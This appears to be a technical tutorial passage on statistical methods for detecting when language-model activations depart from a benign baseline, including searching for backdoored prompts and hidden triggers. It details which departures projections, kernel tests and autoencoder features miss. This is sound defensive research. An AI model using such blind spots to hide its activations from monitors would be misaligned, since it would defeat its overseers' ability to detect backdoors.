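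Huang and colleagues suggest that if a search finds a view that no such algorithm could have produced from noise, the data probably have real structure. The inference is weaker for activations because the theorem assumes independent Gaussian points, and heavy tails or clusters in the baseline would also produce such views.

Real structure can also be hard to find. Non-Gaussian component analysis is the problem of recovering a few hidden non-Gaussian directions in data that are otherwise Gaussian. It is difficult mainly when the distribution along those directions has the same low moments (the averages of z, z², z³ and so on) as a Gaussian. Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Alistair Stewart proved in 2017 that the problem is then very hard for any method that uses the data only through averages.

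In p dimensions, such methods need roughly p^(k/2) points if the k-th moment is the first that differs from the reference, although about p points are enough for a search with no time limit. Ignoring constants, in 4,096 dimensions these methods need about 4,000 activations to find a difference in variance, 260,000 for a difference that begins with skewness, and 17 million for one that begins with excess kurtosis.

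Marriott's three clusters in the ratio 1:4:1 match the first five moments of a Gaussian, even after adding Gaussian noise and rescaling to variance 1. Finding them would take about 70 billion activations. Lattice-based algorithms can need fewer when the hidden values are exactly discrete, but they fail with even a little noise. A difference from the baseline in mean or variance is therefore far easier to find than a subtle difference in shape.

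### Spurious minima of kurtosis

Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, studied a search for the direction with the lowest excess kurtosis, which should separate two equal clusters. In their model, the clusters differ only within a small signal subspace, and all directions perpendicular to it contain only Gaussian noise. They proved that if the noise has at least n − 1 dimensions and n is even, some direction within it has an excess kurtosis of exactly −2 in the sample, the lowest possible value. This direction comes from the same two-spot construction as above. The true direction has a higher excess kurtosis because its clusters have some width, so the search ranks it below the noise direction.

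With more points, the floor is out of reach but false minima remain. Grozavescu and Girolami ran searches on pure noise with m between 4 and 252 dimensions and n between 400 and 25,600 points. The lowest excess kurtosis found was about

−6.36 √(m/n)

as long as it stayed well above −2. Extrapolated to 4,096 dimensions, the formula says that noise would still reach −1 with about 166,000 activations. The true clusters in their main experiments had an excess kurtosis of −0.23, and noise would match that until n reached about 3 million. The extrapolation is a long one, and their data fit a slower growth with m almost equally well. Even so, kurtosis needs far more data than the mean, for which 166,000 activations reduce the spurious shift to 0.16.

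Searching for high kurtosis is no safer. Projecting onto a direction that points straight at one activation makes that activation an extreme outlier. In Grozavescu and Girolami's test with 256 dimensions, pointing at the longest observation gave an excess kurtosis of 88, although the true value was 0. With 500 activations and 4,096 dimensions, it would be nearly 400. Someone looking for a few backdoored prompts this way could find, for every prompt in the sample, a direction that makes it look like an outlier.

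One response is to search one half of the data and check the result on the other half. Grozavescu and Girolami tested this on a problem with 16 dimensions, to which they added up to 240 coordinates of pure noise. The noise did not make the clusters harder to tell apart for someone who knew the model. But as dimensions were added, the directions found by the unrestricted search became nearly perpendicular to the true one. These directions had excess kurtosis close to 0 on the second half of the data, so the check correctly identified them as spurious.

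The check could only rank the directions that the search found. With 800 points in the second half of the data, chance sometimes made a spurious direction score higher than the true one. With 12,800, the check would have ranked the true direction first, but the search never found it. Doubling the data hardly changed the directions that the unrestricted search found. A researcher who splits the data and finds nothing has therefore learned only that the search failed, not that the activations match the baseline.

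### More data

The spurious shift in the mean falls as 1/√n. Bringing it below 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions takes about 410,000 independent activations. A large collection of ordinary text contains many more tokens than that, though they are not independent. The limit is often the size of the new sample, since a researcher may have only a few hundred suspicious prompts.

Finding a large departure takes less data, as the table above shows for a shift of 5. Likewise, the guarantee that Mukherjee and colleagues proved for their Wasserstein search holds when p is comparable to n. A real departure has to exceed the level found in pure noise, but the pure-noise results do not rule out finding one.

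### Fewer directions to search

The other remedies search fewer directions. Bickel and colleagues proved that if p/n converges to a positive value and each direction uses only a few of the p coordinates, all projections of noise become Gaussian again. With 500 activations, the largest spurious shift is about 0.17 along any single coordinate and about 0.5 along any combination of ten coordinates, compared with 2.9 for an unrestricted search.

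The restriction helps only if the real departure is also sparse. If the departure is spread over all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, the best ten capture about 16% of it, and a shift of 5 appears as 0.8. The individual coordinates have no meaning of their own, so there is little reason to expect the departure to be sparse in them.

A fixed list of candidate directions is a more promising form of sparsity. If a researcher checks a new sample of 500 activations along 65,536 directions from a sparse autoencoder trained on other data, the largest spurious shift is about 0.2. The list can be long because the noise level depends on the logarithm of its length. This approach misses any departure that isn't close to one of the listed directions.

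Radojicic, Nordhausen and Virta (2021), in *Kurtosis-Based Projection Pursuit for Matrix-Valued Data*, restrict the search for data that form a grid. They give each row and each column a weight, and multiply the two to get the weight of each cell. For a brain scan of 64 × 64 pixels, this leaves 126 free numbers instead of 4,095. With 500 noise images, it would cut the largest spurious shift from 2.9 to about 0.7. A single activation has no such grid, but one token's activations from 32 layers form a table of 32 × 4,096. A search could look for one direction shared by all layers and a weight for each layer. This would suit a departure that keeps the same direction across layers, but would miss one that changes direction.

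### A subspace known in advance

Grozavescu and Girolami recommend searching only the signal subspace when it is known. In their model this restriction loses nothing, because adding a noise direction to an informative one can only bring a negative excess kurtosis closer to 0. They knew the subspace because their data came from a measuring process with known equations.

Language models have a partial equivalent. An attention head with 128 internal dimensions can write only to a 128-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and the model's weights determine which one. With 500 activations, searching only that subspace would reduce the spurious shift from 2.9 to 0.5. However, the researcher needs a reason to suspect that head, and the directions outside the subspace are not pure noise, since other parts of the model write to them.

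If the subspace is unknown, principal component analysis can estimate it. Grozavescu and Girolami compared a kurtosis search in the true subspace with principal component analysis, which first has to find the subspace. For each method, they measured the smallest gain (how strongly the difference between the clusters shows in the data) required to come within about 15° of the right direction. With 1,024 dimensions and 4,096 points, the kurtosis search required a gain of 0.92 and principal component analysis required 2.20. With 32 dimensions and 262,144 points, principal component analysis did better, requiring 0.22 against 0.49 for the kurtosis search.

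Their theory predicts that the ratio of the two thresholds grows as (n/p²)^(1/8) for a known subspace of fixed dimension. The measured exponent was 0.156, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.118 to 0.174, which includes 1/8. The theory also predicts that the threshold for the kurtosis search grows as the 1/8 power of the subspace's dimension, but the measured exponent was 0.325 (0.259 to 0.399). Irrelevant dimensions raised the threshold more than predicted, at least between 2 and 32 dimensions.

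The two methods performed equally well at about 0.6p² activations in p dimensions, which would be 10 million activations in 4,096 dimensions. This number doesn't generalize well to other data. It fell to a quarter when the accepted error was 20° instead of 10°, and to a hundredth when the difference between the clusters was the strongest source of variance.

### What principal components throw away

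The most common remedy is to keep only the leading principal components, which reduces the noise. With 50 components and 500 activations, the largest spurious shift in the mean is about 0.3. But the leading components are the directions of highest variance, and a departure may lie in a direction with little variance. Radojicic and colleagues note that principal component analysis cannot in general recover the direction that best separates two groups. *Experiments with Random Projection* (2013) gives an example in which pairs of Gaussian clusters lie along different axes, so discarding any one component merges a pair.

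Suppose the baseline activations have a standard deviation of 1 in 50 directions and 0.1 in the other 4,046. A shift of five baseline standard deviations in one of the low-variance directions moves the activations by only 0.5. Pooling equal numbers of baseline and new activations raises the variance in that direction from 0.01 to 0.07, still far below 1. An analysis that keeps only the 50 largest principal components therefore discards the whole shift. This could partly explain why EleutherAI's detectors lost accuracy when they used only the largest components.

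Random projection does not favour high-variance directions, and *Experiments with Random Projection* reports that it roughly preserves the separation between clusters. That works when the distance between clusters is comparable to their overall radius. Whitened noise in 4,096 dimensions has a radius of 64, so a shift of 5 is small by comparison. In a random 50-dimensional subspace, the real shift would shrink to about 0.55 and the spurious shift would be 0.3, so the ratio of real to spurious shift would be no better than before.

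The order of the steps offers a partial solution. Finding the principal components of the new sample after whitening with the baseline, as in the closed form of the anomaly index, puts quiet directions on an equal footing with the others. The shift still has to rise above the noise. If a fraction q of the new activations moves by D standard deviations, the leading component begins to align with the shift only when

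qD² > √(p/n)

For 500 activations that all move together, the smallest detectable shift is about 1.7 standard deviations. If only 1% of activations move, by five standard deviations, the researcher needs more than 65,000 activations before the leading component points even partly in the direction of the shift.

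## Which departures are hard to see in any flat projection?

If all the new activations shift the same way, one direction shows the whole departure, and enough data will reveal it. Other departures change the projection onto each direction only slightly, or change it in ways that common projection indices don't measure.

Every departure from the reference distribution changes at least one projection onto a line, because two distributions with the same projection onto every line must be identical. Harald Cramér and Herman Wold published this theorem in 1936. The proof uses the characteristic function, the average of exp(i t·x) over all points x, which determines a distribution. Any vector t is a number s times a direction a, so t·x equals s(a·x), which depends only on the projection of x onto a. The projections onto all lines therefore determine the characteristic function, and with it the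 distribution.

Sometimes a limited set of lines is enough to tell two distributions apart. Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford (2022), in *A Cramér–Wold theorem for elliptical distributions*, proved that in p dimensions, (p² + p)/2 well-chosen lines can distinguish any two elliptical distributions, including Gaussians, and that fewer lines are not enough. In 4,096 dimensions that is about 8.4 million lines, the number of distinct entries in the covariance matrix. *Two statistical problems for multivariate mixture distributions* (2025) describes tests that instead use random projections, which work in principle when the distributions' moments don't grow too fast. None of these results guarantees that the difference along any line is large enough to detect in a realistic sample.

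### Three departures that projections barely show

Suppose X and Y are independent Gaussian coordinates of a whitened baseline. In the new sample, Y equals X or −X with equal probability. Each coordinate on its own is still Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance is still 0 because the cases Y = X and Y = −X cancel.

Along a direction at angle φ to the X axis, the excess kurtosis of the new sample is

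3 sin²(2φ)

The excess kurtosis of the projection is 0 along either axis, 1.5 at 22.5° and 3 along the diagonal. On the diagonal, half of the points project onto exactly 0, and the other half spread out more widely than they do along either axis. A plot of X against Y shows two crossing lines where the baseline has a round cloud, so a viewer would notice the change immediately.

That plot is hard to find. If the anomaly index counts all the new points, the scatter is the same in every direction, so no plane stands out. A search for high kurtosis has a maximum to climb towards, but a random starting direction in 4,096 dimensions has an average excess kurtosis of less than a millionth.

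A parity rule can produce a change that kurtosis doesn't detect either. Take k coordinates that are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. They are independent in the baseline, but in the new sample their product is always 1, so the number of −1s is even. Any k − 1 of them are still independent, because the remaining one is set to make the product 1. All moments below order k are therefore unchanged, and if k is 5 or more, no direction shows any change in mean, variance, skewness or kurtosis.

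The direction that weights all k coordinates equally does reveal the rule. With k = 10, the baseline takes eleven evenly spaced values along this direction, and the new sample takes only six of them. But noise can hide the difference, especially when k is large. If every coordinate also has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the densities at the centre differ by 16% for k = 10, 1.4% for k = 20 and 0.01% for k = 40.

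Shapes can hide from moments in the same way. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, constructed a ring-shaped distribution with the same mean, covariance and fourth-order moments as a filled disk, although the ring has a hole about 30% as wide as the whole shape. He also proved a limit for tests based on moments. To detect a feature of relative size ε that contains a fraction f of the points, the test needs moments of order at least

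ln(1/f) / (2ε)

Detecting a feature that is a tenth of the size of the data and contains 5% of the points requires moments of order at least 15, while kurtosis has order 4. This limit does not apply to methods that don't use moments.

In the third case, the activations change in length. Suppose every whitened activation in 4,096 dimensions becomes 5% longer. For a Gaussian baseline, the table compares what a researcher would measure before and after the change.

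| Measurement | Baseline | After 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation along one direction | 1 | 1.05 |
| Points beyond 3 standard deviations along it | 0.27% | 0.43% |
| Average length | 64.0 | 67.2 |
| Points above the usual squared-distance cut-off of 4,275 | 2.5% | 99% |

The standard deviation of the lengths is about 0.7, so the growth moves a typical length by about 4.5 standard deviations. The length of one activation is therefore enough to show that a change is likely. Along a single direction, even 500 activations are not enough, because their estimated standard deviation has a standard error of 0.03. The growth adds only a little in each direction, but the length combines the contributions from all of them.

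A tour with the anomaly index would handle this case badly because it would select nearly all of the new activations, which lie outside the ellipsoid, and then show them in a plane where most of them look normal. The easy remedy is to plot length as an extra axis or to compare the lengths directly. In Kaleche's tests on text embeddings in nine dimensions, comparing Mahalanobis distances detected all 200 altered samples at a 1% false-alarm rate, although the alteration had preserved the mean and covariance. If benign lengths already vary by 5%, however, growing by 5% shifts an activation's length by only about one standard deviation.

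### Days of the week on a ring

The three cases above are constructed, but language models also contain structure that a single direction cannot represent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, in calendar order. The circles are still linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

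The right two-dimensional view shows the whole ring of days, but a one-dimensional view flattens it onto a line, so its two sides overlap. Along the axis through Monday, for example, Tuesday and Sunday fall on the same point. If the seven days are equally common and evenly spaced, every direction in the plane of the ring has an excess kurtosis of −1.5, so a search for low kurtosis would lead to the plane but would not favor any direction within it.

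The ring also has an empty centre. The anomaly index would not flag a new activation there, just as it does not flag one in the gap between English and French prompts, but a viewer looking at the right plane would see it inside the ring.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) shows how the usual plot of the first two principal components can miss the ring. In Llama 3.1 8B's activations on sentences that stated a clock time and a day, the first component mostly encoded the time, and the ring lay in the plane of the second and third. The usual plot therefore shows the ring edge-on.

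The weekday ring is hard to see in ordinary text, even in the correct plane. Using web excerpts that ended in a weekday, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. They replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 and seven distinct clusters appeared, because the earlier words had mostly moved all seven days together. A researcher can make such matched versions when the suspected change is a single word, but not when the new sample consists of unrelated prompts.

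How to interpret a new activation on an arc between two days depends on whether the arcs mean anything. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted smooth curves through the days and found that they closely matched the geometry of the model's outputs. Gupta and colleagues found smooth changes in behaviour only when they moved activations along the ring at a late layer. At layer 2, the outputs changed little near each day and quickly in between, and natural text did not fill the arcs. An activation halfway between two days would then be a departure from the baseline rather than a representation of a time between them.

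Uncertainty moved activations towards the centre instead. Their average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller when a prompt was evenly split between two days than when it clearly indicated one. A new sample full of uncertain dates would contract within the plane, so the researcher would have to look for it in the smallest eigenvalues of the whitened scatter.

If the days of the week on the ring are all equally common and the model starts representing each day as the next one, the cloud of activations stays exactly the same, so no comparison of two samples can detect the change. To notice the error, a researcher has to keep track of which text produced which activation.

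### Curves that look straight

Some quantities follow curves that need more than two dimensions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text, which it needs to predict line breaks. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95% of their variance.

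A linear prediction of the count from the activations still accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count (R² = 0.985). In a view along the predicting direction, the counts would appear in order and the representation would look like a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also reports that models' estimates of a distribution's mean can be read linearly in a local region, even though the underlying representation is strongly curved.

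Such a view can miss activations that leave the curve. For example, a new activation exactly halfway between the averages for counts of 20 and 100 gets an ordinary linear prediction of about 60, but it may be far from the point on the curve for a count of 60. A tour would need to move through all six dimensions to show this. Single activations are also noisier than averages. Classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained to predict the count from single tokens were off by about five characters.

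A flat projection may still capture what the model uses for a given task. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) cites evidence that language models represent numbers on curves but compare them along linear directions. A departure that affects these comparisons could therefore appear in a flat projection, but seeing one that affects only a number's identity might require the rest of the curve.

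### Many features in the same dimensions

A model can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions if only a few are active at once, an idea called superposition. The concepts' directions cannot then all be perpendicular, so *How to track your tangent space* (2026) requires them only to be nearly perpendicular. Engels and colleagues extended superposition to features that each occupy a small subspace, such as the rings.

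According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a widely used sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 Small (768 dimensions) has 24,576 features. Even if each view showed two features clearly, it would take 12,288 views to see every feature once. The other active features would appear in each view as background noise.

The limits of flat projections matter most when different inputs change in different ways. Suppose each of 1,000 new activations moves five standard deviations along its own direction in a whitened space of 4,096 dimensions, and these directions are all at right angles to one another. A plane containing two of the directions shows two displaced points and 998 that look ordinary. The leading principal component would not reveal the changes either, because only one activation in 1,000 moves along each direction.

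Researchers can detect the change from the activations' lengths. A shift of this size hardly affects the squared distance of one activation, but if the baseline is Gaussian and the researcher knows its mean and covariance, the average over all 1,000 rises by almost nine standard errors. The sample has clearly moved, but the researcher can't see how in any flat projection.

New combinations of familiar features can be even harder to see. Suppose benign texts mention any two of three topics together but never all three. New texts could combine all three while keeping the frequency of each topic and each pair the same, so the mean and covariance would not change, as in the parity example.

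### Slices for hollow shapes

Projection piles all the points of a shape on top of one another, so a hollow sphere looks much like a solid one. Laa, Cook and Valencia (2019), in *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data*, added a way to look inside. For each view, spanned by directions a₁ and a₂, the computer measures how far every centred point x lies from the viewing plane:

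v = ‖x − (x·a₁)a₁ − (x·a₂)a₂‖

It highlights the points for which v is below a chosen thickness h and fades the others. A slice through the centre of a sphere shows a circle if the sphere is hollow and a filled disk if it is solid. Slices can also reveal dense spots. In 1986, David Coleman simulated a five-dimensional data set, supposedly measurements of pollen grains. A thin slice shows the word "EUREKA" near the centre of the data, where projections generally hide it.

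The viewer still has to come across a good slice. Section pursuit, which Laa, Cook and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Hole or Grain?*, searches for one. It divides the view into bins and finds the share of the slice's points in each bin, sₖ, and the share of the remaining points, cₖ. The index for holes is

I = Σₖ (cₖ − sₖ), counting only differences above a noise threshold

The index is high when the slice has few points where the rest of the data has many. Reversing the subtraction gives an index for dense spots. Even a solid ball's points pile up near the centre when projected, and in ten dimensions about three quarters of them land within half the radius. The method reweights the bins to correct for this.

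Both methods either compare a slice with the sample it came from or leave the viewer to judge it. A researcher could look for departures from a baseline by taking the same slice of the baseline and the new sample, then setting cₖ to the baseline slice's share in each bin. A ring that is empty in benign text but filled in the new sample would then score high.

The share of points in a thin slice falls quickly as the number of dimensions grows. If the data fill a ball and the slice's thickness h is a tenth of the radius, Laa and colleagues calculate that the slice contains 15% of the points in three dimensions, 2% in four and 0.2% in five. In ten dimensions, the same formula gives about one point in 20 million. The slice tour compensates with thicker slices, by default setting h to 0.1^(1/(p − 2)) of the radius in p dimensions. That is 0.46 of the radius in five dimensions but more than 0.999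 in 4,096, where the slice extends almost to the edge of the ball. Slices are therefore suited to activations already reduced to a handful of dimensions, such as the subspace of the weekday ring.

### Kernel comparisons

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two points are. With the Gaussian kernel

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²)

the similarity is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth γ. The squared maximum mean discrepancy between baseline points x and new points y is

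MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

With unlimited data, the discrepancy is 0 only if the two distributions are equal, so in principle it can detect sign flips, parity rules and hollow shapes. To judge a value from finite samples, the researcher pools the points, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the discrepancy for each split.

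Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, challenged the belief that such tests work equally well in any number of dimensions. Some earlier simulations had shifted every coordinate, which made the problem easier as coordinates were added. Reddi and colleagues held constant the information that separates the two distributions, for example by shifting only one coordinate. At every bandwidth they tried, the tests became less likely to detect the difference as they added dimensions.

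With a wide bandwidth, the test mostly compares the two sample means, and it can lose much of its sensitivity to a shift between them as the dimension grows. Suppose both samples have 500 whitened activations and the new one is shifted by half a standard deviation along one direction. The shift adds 0.25 on average to the squared distance between the means. With no shift, chance alone makes that squared distance vary, and 0.25 is 11 times the standard deviation of this variation in 16 dimensions but only 0.7 times in 4,096.

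Pure changes of shape are harder to detect. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) examines a related test for dependence between two high-dimensional vectors. The test does no better than chance when the vectors depend on each other only nonlinearly, with no correlation between their coordinates. The sign flip is a dependence of this kind, so a kernel test in all 4,096 dimensions would probably miss it.

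The bandwidth also matters in few dimensions. A common default is the median distance between points. On the altered embeddings described above, Kaleche found an AUROC of 0.60 with this default and 1.00 with bandwidths a quarter as large or smaller. When he planted small blobs of known size in the data, the best bandwidth was typically about 1.1 times the blob's size, although single runs ranged from 0.65 to 4.07. A researcher who doesn't know the size of the departure can try several bandwidths. This helps much less in 4,096 whitened dimensions, because nearly all pairs of points are about 90 ± 1 apart and no bandwidth isolates a small neighbourhood. The nearest-neighbour test of Zakharov and colleagues has no bandwidth to set and was competitive with kernel tests in their experiments, but it depends on the same distances.

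Applying the kernel to projected data avoids the crowded distances. In *Projection pursuit via kernel mean embeddings*, Duembgen searches for views that maximise the discrepancy between the projected data and a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the data. Replacing the mixture with projected baseline activations would make this a search for departures from the baseline. In the plane of the sign flip, the discrepancy would respond to the cross even though the covariance is unchanged.

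Unlike the anomaly index, this index has no closed-form solution. With 500 activations in each sample, each view involves about half a million pairs of points, so searching 10,000 views means computing about 5 billion kernel values. This is feasible, but a small squint angle and spurious views remain problems, as they are for other indices.

### Comparing learned features

A sparse autoencoder represents activations in different coordinates. Each of its features is active only when an activation passes a threshold along some direction, so counting how often features are active can reveal changes that leave the mean and covariance unchanged. For example, if new activations gather in the centre of the weekday ring, the features for individual days should be active less often. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies such features to unusual inputs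 because, ideally, each stands for one concept that a person can recognise.

Curved structures fit this ideal poorly. In the character-counting study, ten features covered the 150 counts, and usually two were active at a time. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. To reconstruct a curved concept such as years or temperature, the autoencoders needed many more features than the curve's subspace has dimensions, and these features were partly redundant. Some features for years responded to the last digit, while others tracked the decade.

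A single change in the year can therefore appear as small changes in many features, and a researcher who tests them one by one may find none convincing. Grouping the features would help. Engels and colleagues found their rings by grouping features that point in similar directions, but in Bhalla and colleagues' comparison this method did not recover the right groups. Grouping features that tend to be active together, or to exclude one another, worked better. It recovered temperature, colour and political bias without labels, along with an unexpected group for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the approach unreliable, because many features respond to more than one thing.

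*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for features that change in the same direction across several variants of a prompt, for instance in at least four of five. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, 37.5% of features would pass that test. The method also requires large changes and checks the selected features on separate variants. The changes persisted on those variants for 27 autoencoders from eight language models.

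The learned features also omit part of each activation. Bhalla and colleagues analysed only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance, but that still leaves up to 15% unexplained. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text is unlikely to learn a direction that only a hidden trigger activates, so a departure may well lie in the omitted part. A researcher can check by subtracting the reconstruction from each activation and comparing the length and direction of the remainder with those of remainders from benign activations.

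## How can a real shift be told from chance or a harmless difference?

Suppose a researcher records layer 16 activations from a language model on 1,000 suspicious prompts, and a search finds a direction along which they differ from a benign baseline. Either chance or a harmless difference between the two sets of prompts can produce such a direction. The researcher should deal with harmless differences first, because a statistical test can show that the samples differ but not why.

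### Matching the two samples

Suppose 40% of the new prompts and 10% of the baseline prompts are in German, and that German moves activations by six standard deviations along some direction. The averages along that direction then differ by 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 standard deviations, even if nothing else has changed. With 1,000 prompts in each sample, this difference is about 15 standard errors, and collecting more prompts would make the result look even more certain.

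To prevent this, the researcher pairs each new prompt with a benign one that matches its topic, language, format and approximate length. Both activations must come from the same layer and token position, and the paired prompts should end in the same token where possible. Comparing the pairs at layer 0 checks the matching, since any separation there comes from the tokens themselves.

Without exact pairs, the researcher can group the prompts by language and length and compare them only within groups. Cook (2015), in *Data Visualization*, does this with school test scores. To test whether boys and girls differ in mathematics, she shuffles the gender labels within each country, so differences between countries cannot affect the result.

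Matching can also remove the departure that the researcher is looking for. If every harmful question about explosives is paired with a harmless question about explosives, the comparison no longer shows a change of topic. This helps in studying intent, but not in detecting whether users have started asking about explosives. No list of features to match is complete. A second benign sample, collected and matched in the same way as the new one, is a good control. If the search finds an equally large shift in that sample, the procedure is probably creating it.

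### Measuring the shift on held-out data

Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data to choose what to measure and then to measure it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example with neurons whose average activity does not change after a treatment. When the researchers group the neurons by their activity before the treatment, those that started low appear to have increased. Random variation would produce the same pattern, because a neuron with an unusually low first reading will usually have a higher second one. A projection search is more exposed to this problem because it chooses among so many directions.

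To tell a real shift from chance, the researcher searches one half of the data for a direction and measures the shift along it on the other half. Before looking at the second half, the researcher fixes everything the search chose, including the whitening, the layer, the direction and any cut-off. Prompts written from the same template must stay in the same half. Otherwise, the search can find a direction that reflects the template, and the held-out half will appear to confirm it.

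In thousands of dimensions, the held-out shift can be much smaller than the searched one and still be convincing. Suppose a researcher whitens 4,096-dimensional activations with a known covariance and puts 500 prompts from each sample in each half. If every new activation has moved by 2 standard deviations in the same direction, the mean difference found in the searched half will point about 64° away from the true direction of the shift. Along that mean difference, the held-out half shows a shift of only 0.89, but this is 14 standard errors from zero, so the shift is clearly real.

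### Repeating the search on shuffled labels

Splitting leaves less data for the search, and a search that fails leaves nothing worth measuring. A permutation test uses all the data both to search and to test. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* disputes the general claim that using data twice invalidates inference, and this test is a good counterexample. It works as follows:

1. Run the search on the real data and record the highest index.
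2. Pool the activations and shuffle the labels "baseline" and "new", keeping the group sizes the same.
3. Repeat the whole search. For the anomaly index, this means fitting μ and Σ to the points now labelled "baseline", selecting the points outside the new ellipsoid and finding the best view of them.
4. Do this 999 times and count how many shuffles reach the index from the real data.

If the two samples come from the same distribution, the real labelling is one of 1,000 equally likely labellings. Suppose the difference between the means of all 2,000 activations is 2.95 standard deviations. Shuffled labels give 2.86 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 4 of the 999 shuffles reach 2.95. The p-value is

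p = (b + 1)/(w + 1) = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005

where b is the number of shuffles that reach the observed value and w is the total number of shuffles. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this formula is exact under certain conditions. The added 1 counts the real labelling. Without it, the p-value would be 0.004, and it would be 0 if no shuffle reached the observed value. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), most published permutation p-values are too small by about one divided by the number of shuffles.

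A difference of 2.95 corresponds to a true shift of about 0.7. If the researcher had split the data, a shift of that size would have produced a difference of only 0.12 in the held-out half, or 1.9 standard errors. The permutation test is therefore more sensitive here, but the held-out half gives a fair estimate of how far the activations have moved along the chosen direction.

*Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2013) shows why each shuffle needs its own search. Wei and colleagues drew two samples of 50 points from the same 1,000-dimensional Gaussian and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. The samples looked well separated along the classifier's direction, but retraining the classifier on shuffled labels produced about as much separation, so the test correctly found no difference.

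A common mistake is to keep the original direction and shuffle only the projected values. Even when two such samples come from the same distribution, noise alone puts them about 6.3 standard deviations apart along the mean-difference direction. Almost no shuffle of the projected values would produce a gap that large, so the test would return its smallest possible p-value.

Repeating the whole search with shuffled labels also corrects for a badly estimated covariance. Fresh benign activations look too far from a fitted reference, which inflates the index. The activations labeled "new" in a shuffle also look too far from their reference, so the shuffled index is inflated in the same way.

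If the samples contain several tokens from each text, the researcher must shuffle whole texts. Buja, Cook and colleagues similarly kept each worker's measurements together when they shuffled group labels between workers in *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics* (2009), using wage records with up to 13 measurements per worker.

A small p-value can reflect a difference in shape rather than a shift in the mean. Wei and colleagues compared a Gaussian sample with a heavier-tailed one that had the same mean. A test based on the plain difference in means found nothing unusual, but when they divided that difference by its standard error, the test rejected the hypothesis that the distributions were equal. A researcher testing only for a shift in the mean should use the plain difference and samples of equal size. Wei and colleagues proved that this version is valid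 for Gaussian data even if the covariances differ.

*Measure of Strength of Evidence for Visually Observed Differences between Subpopulations* (2021) recommends only balanced shuffles, in which each new group takes half its points from each original group. Other shuffles keep part of a real shift, so the observed value looks less unusual. Balanced shuffles can make the test much more powerful, but the test loses its exact guarantee because the real labelling is not itself balanced.

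### Correcting for many layers and positions

A researcher who tests 32 layers at 4 token positions each runs 128 tests. If these were independent and nothing had changed, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 99.9%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0004. A permutation test with 999 shuffles can't produce a p-value below 0.001, so no result could meet that threshold.

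*Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes a better correction from brain imaging, where researchers test many points in an image at once. For activations, the researcher applies each shuffle of the prompts to every layer and position, and keeps only the largest index from each shuffle. The researcher then compares the observed index at layer 16 with these maxima. If 61 of 999 maxima are at least as large, the corrected p-value is 62/1,000 = 0.062, compared with 0.005 for that layer alone.

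This correction is less likely than Bonferroni to miss a real effect, according to *PERMUTOOLS*. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so 128 tests give fewer than 128 independent chances of a false alarm, and shuffling the layers together accounts for this. If the index is typically larger in some layers, those layers will dominate the maxima. The researcher can avoid this by first converting each index to a p-value and keeping the smallest p-value in each shuffle. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016), in *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*, use synchronised shuffles to correct for several hypotheses on the same data, so a researcher who tries several projection indices can include them in the correction in the same way.

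### Picking the real plot out of twenty

A numerical test checks only for the structure that its index measures. Buja and colleagues proposed a visual test, called the lineup, for structure that nobody has specified in advance. A viewer sees 20 plots and picks the one that looks most different. One shows the real data, and the other 19 show the results of the same search on shuffled labels. If the labels make no difference, the viewer has a one in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct choice gives p = 0.05.

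Several viewers can produce a smaller p-value. If K people choose independently, the probability that at least x of them pick the real plot by chance is

p = Σ C(K, i) (1/20)ⁱ (19/20)ᴷ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = x to K

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from K. For two correct choices out of three this gives 0.007, and for three out of five 0.001.

Viewers who see the same 20 plots are not fully independent, because if the real plot looks striking by chance, it will attract all of them. Graphics Group @ ISU (2020) describes a calculation that allows for some plots being more eye-catching than others. A researcher who has already watched a guided tour of the real data cannot be a viewer, because they may recognise the real plot.

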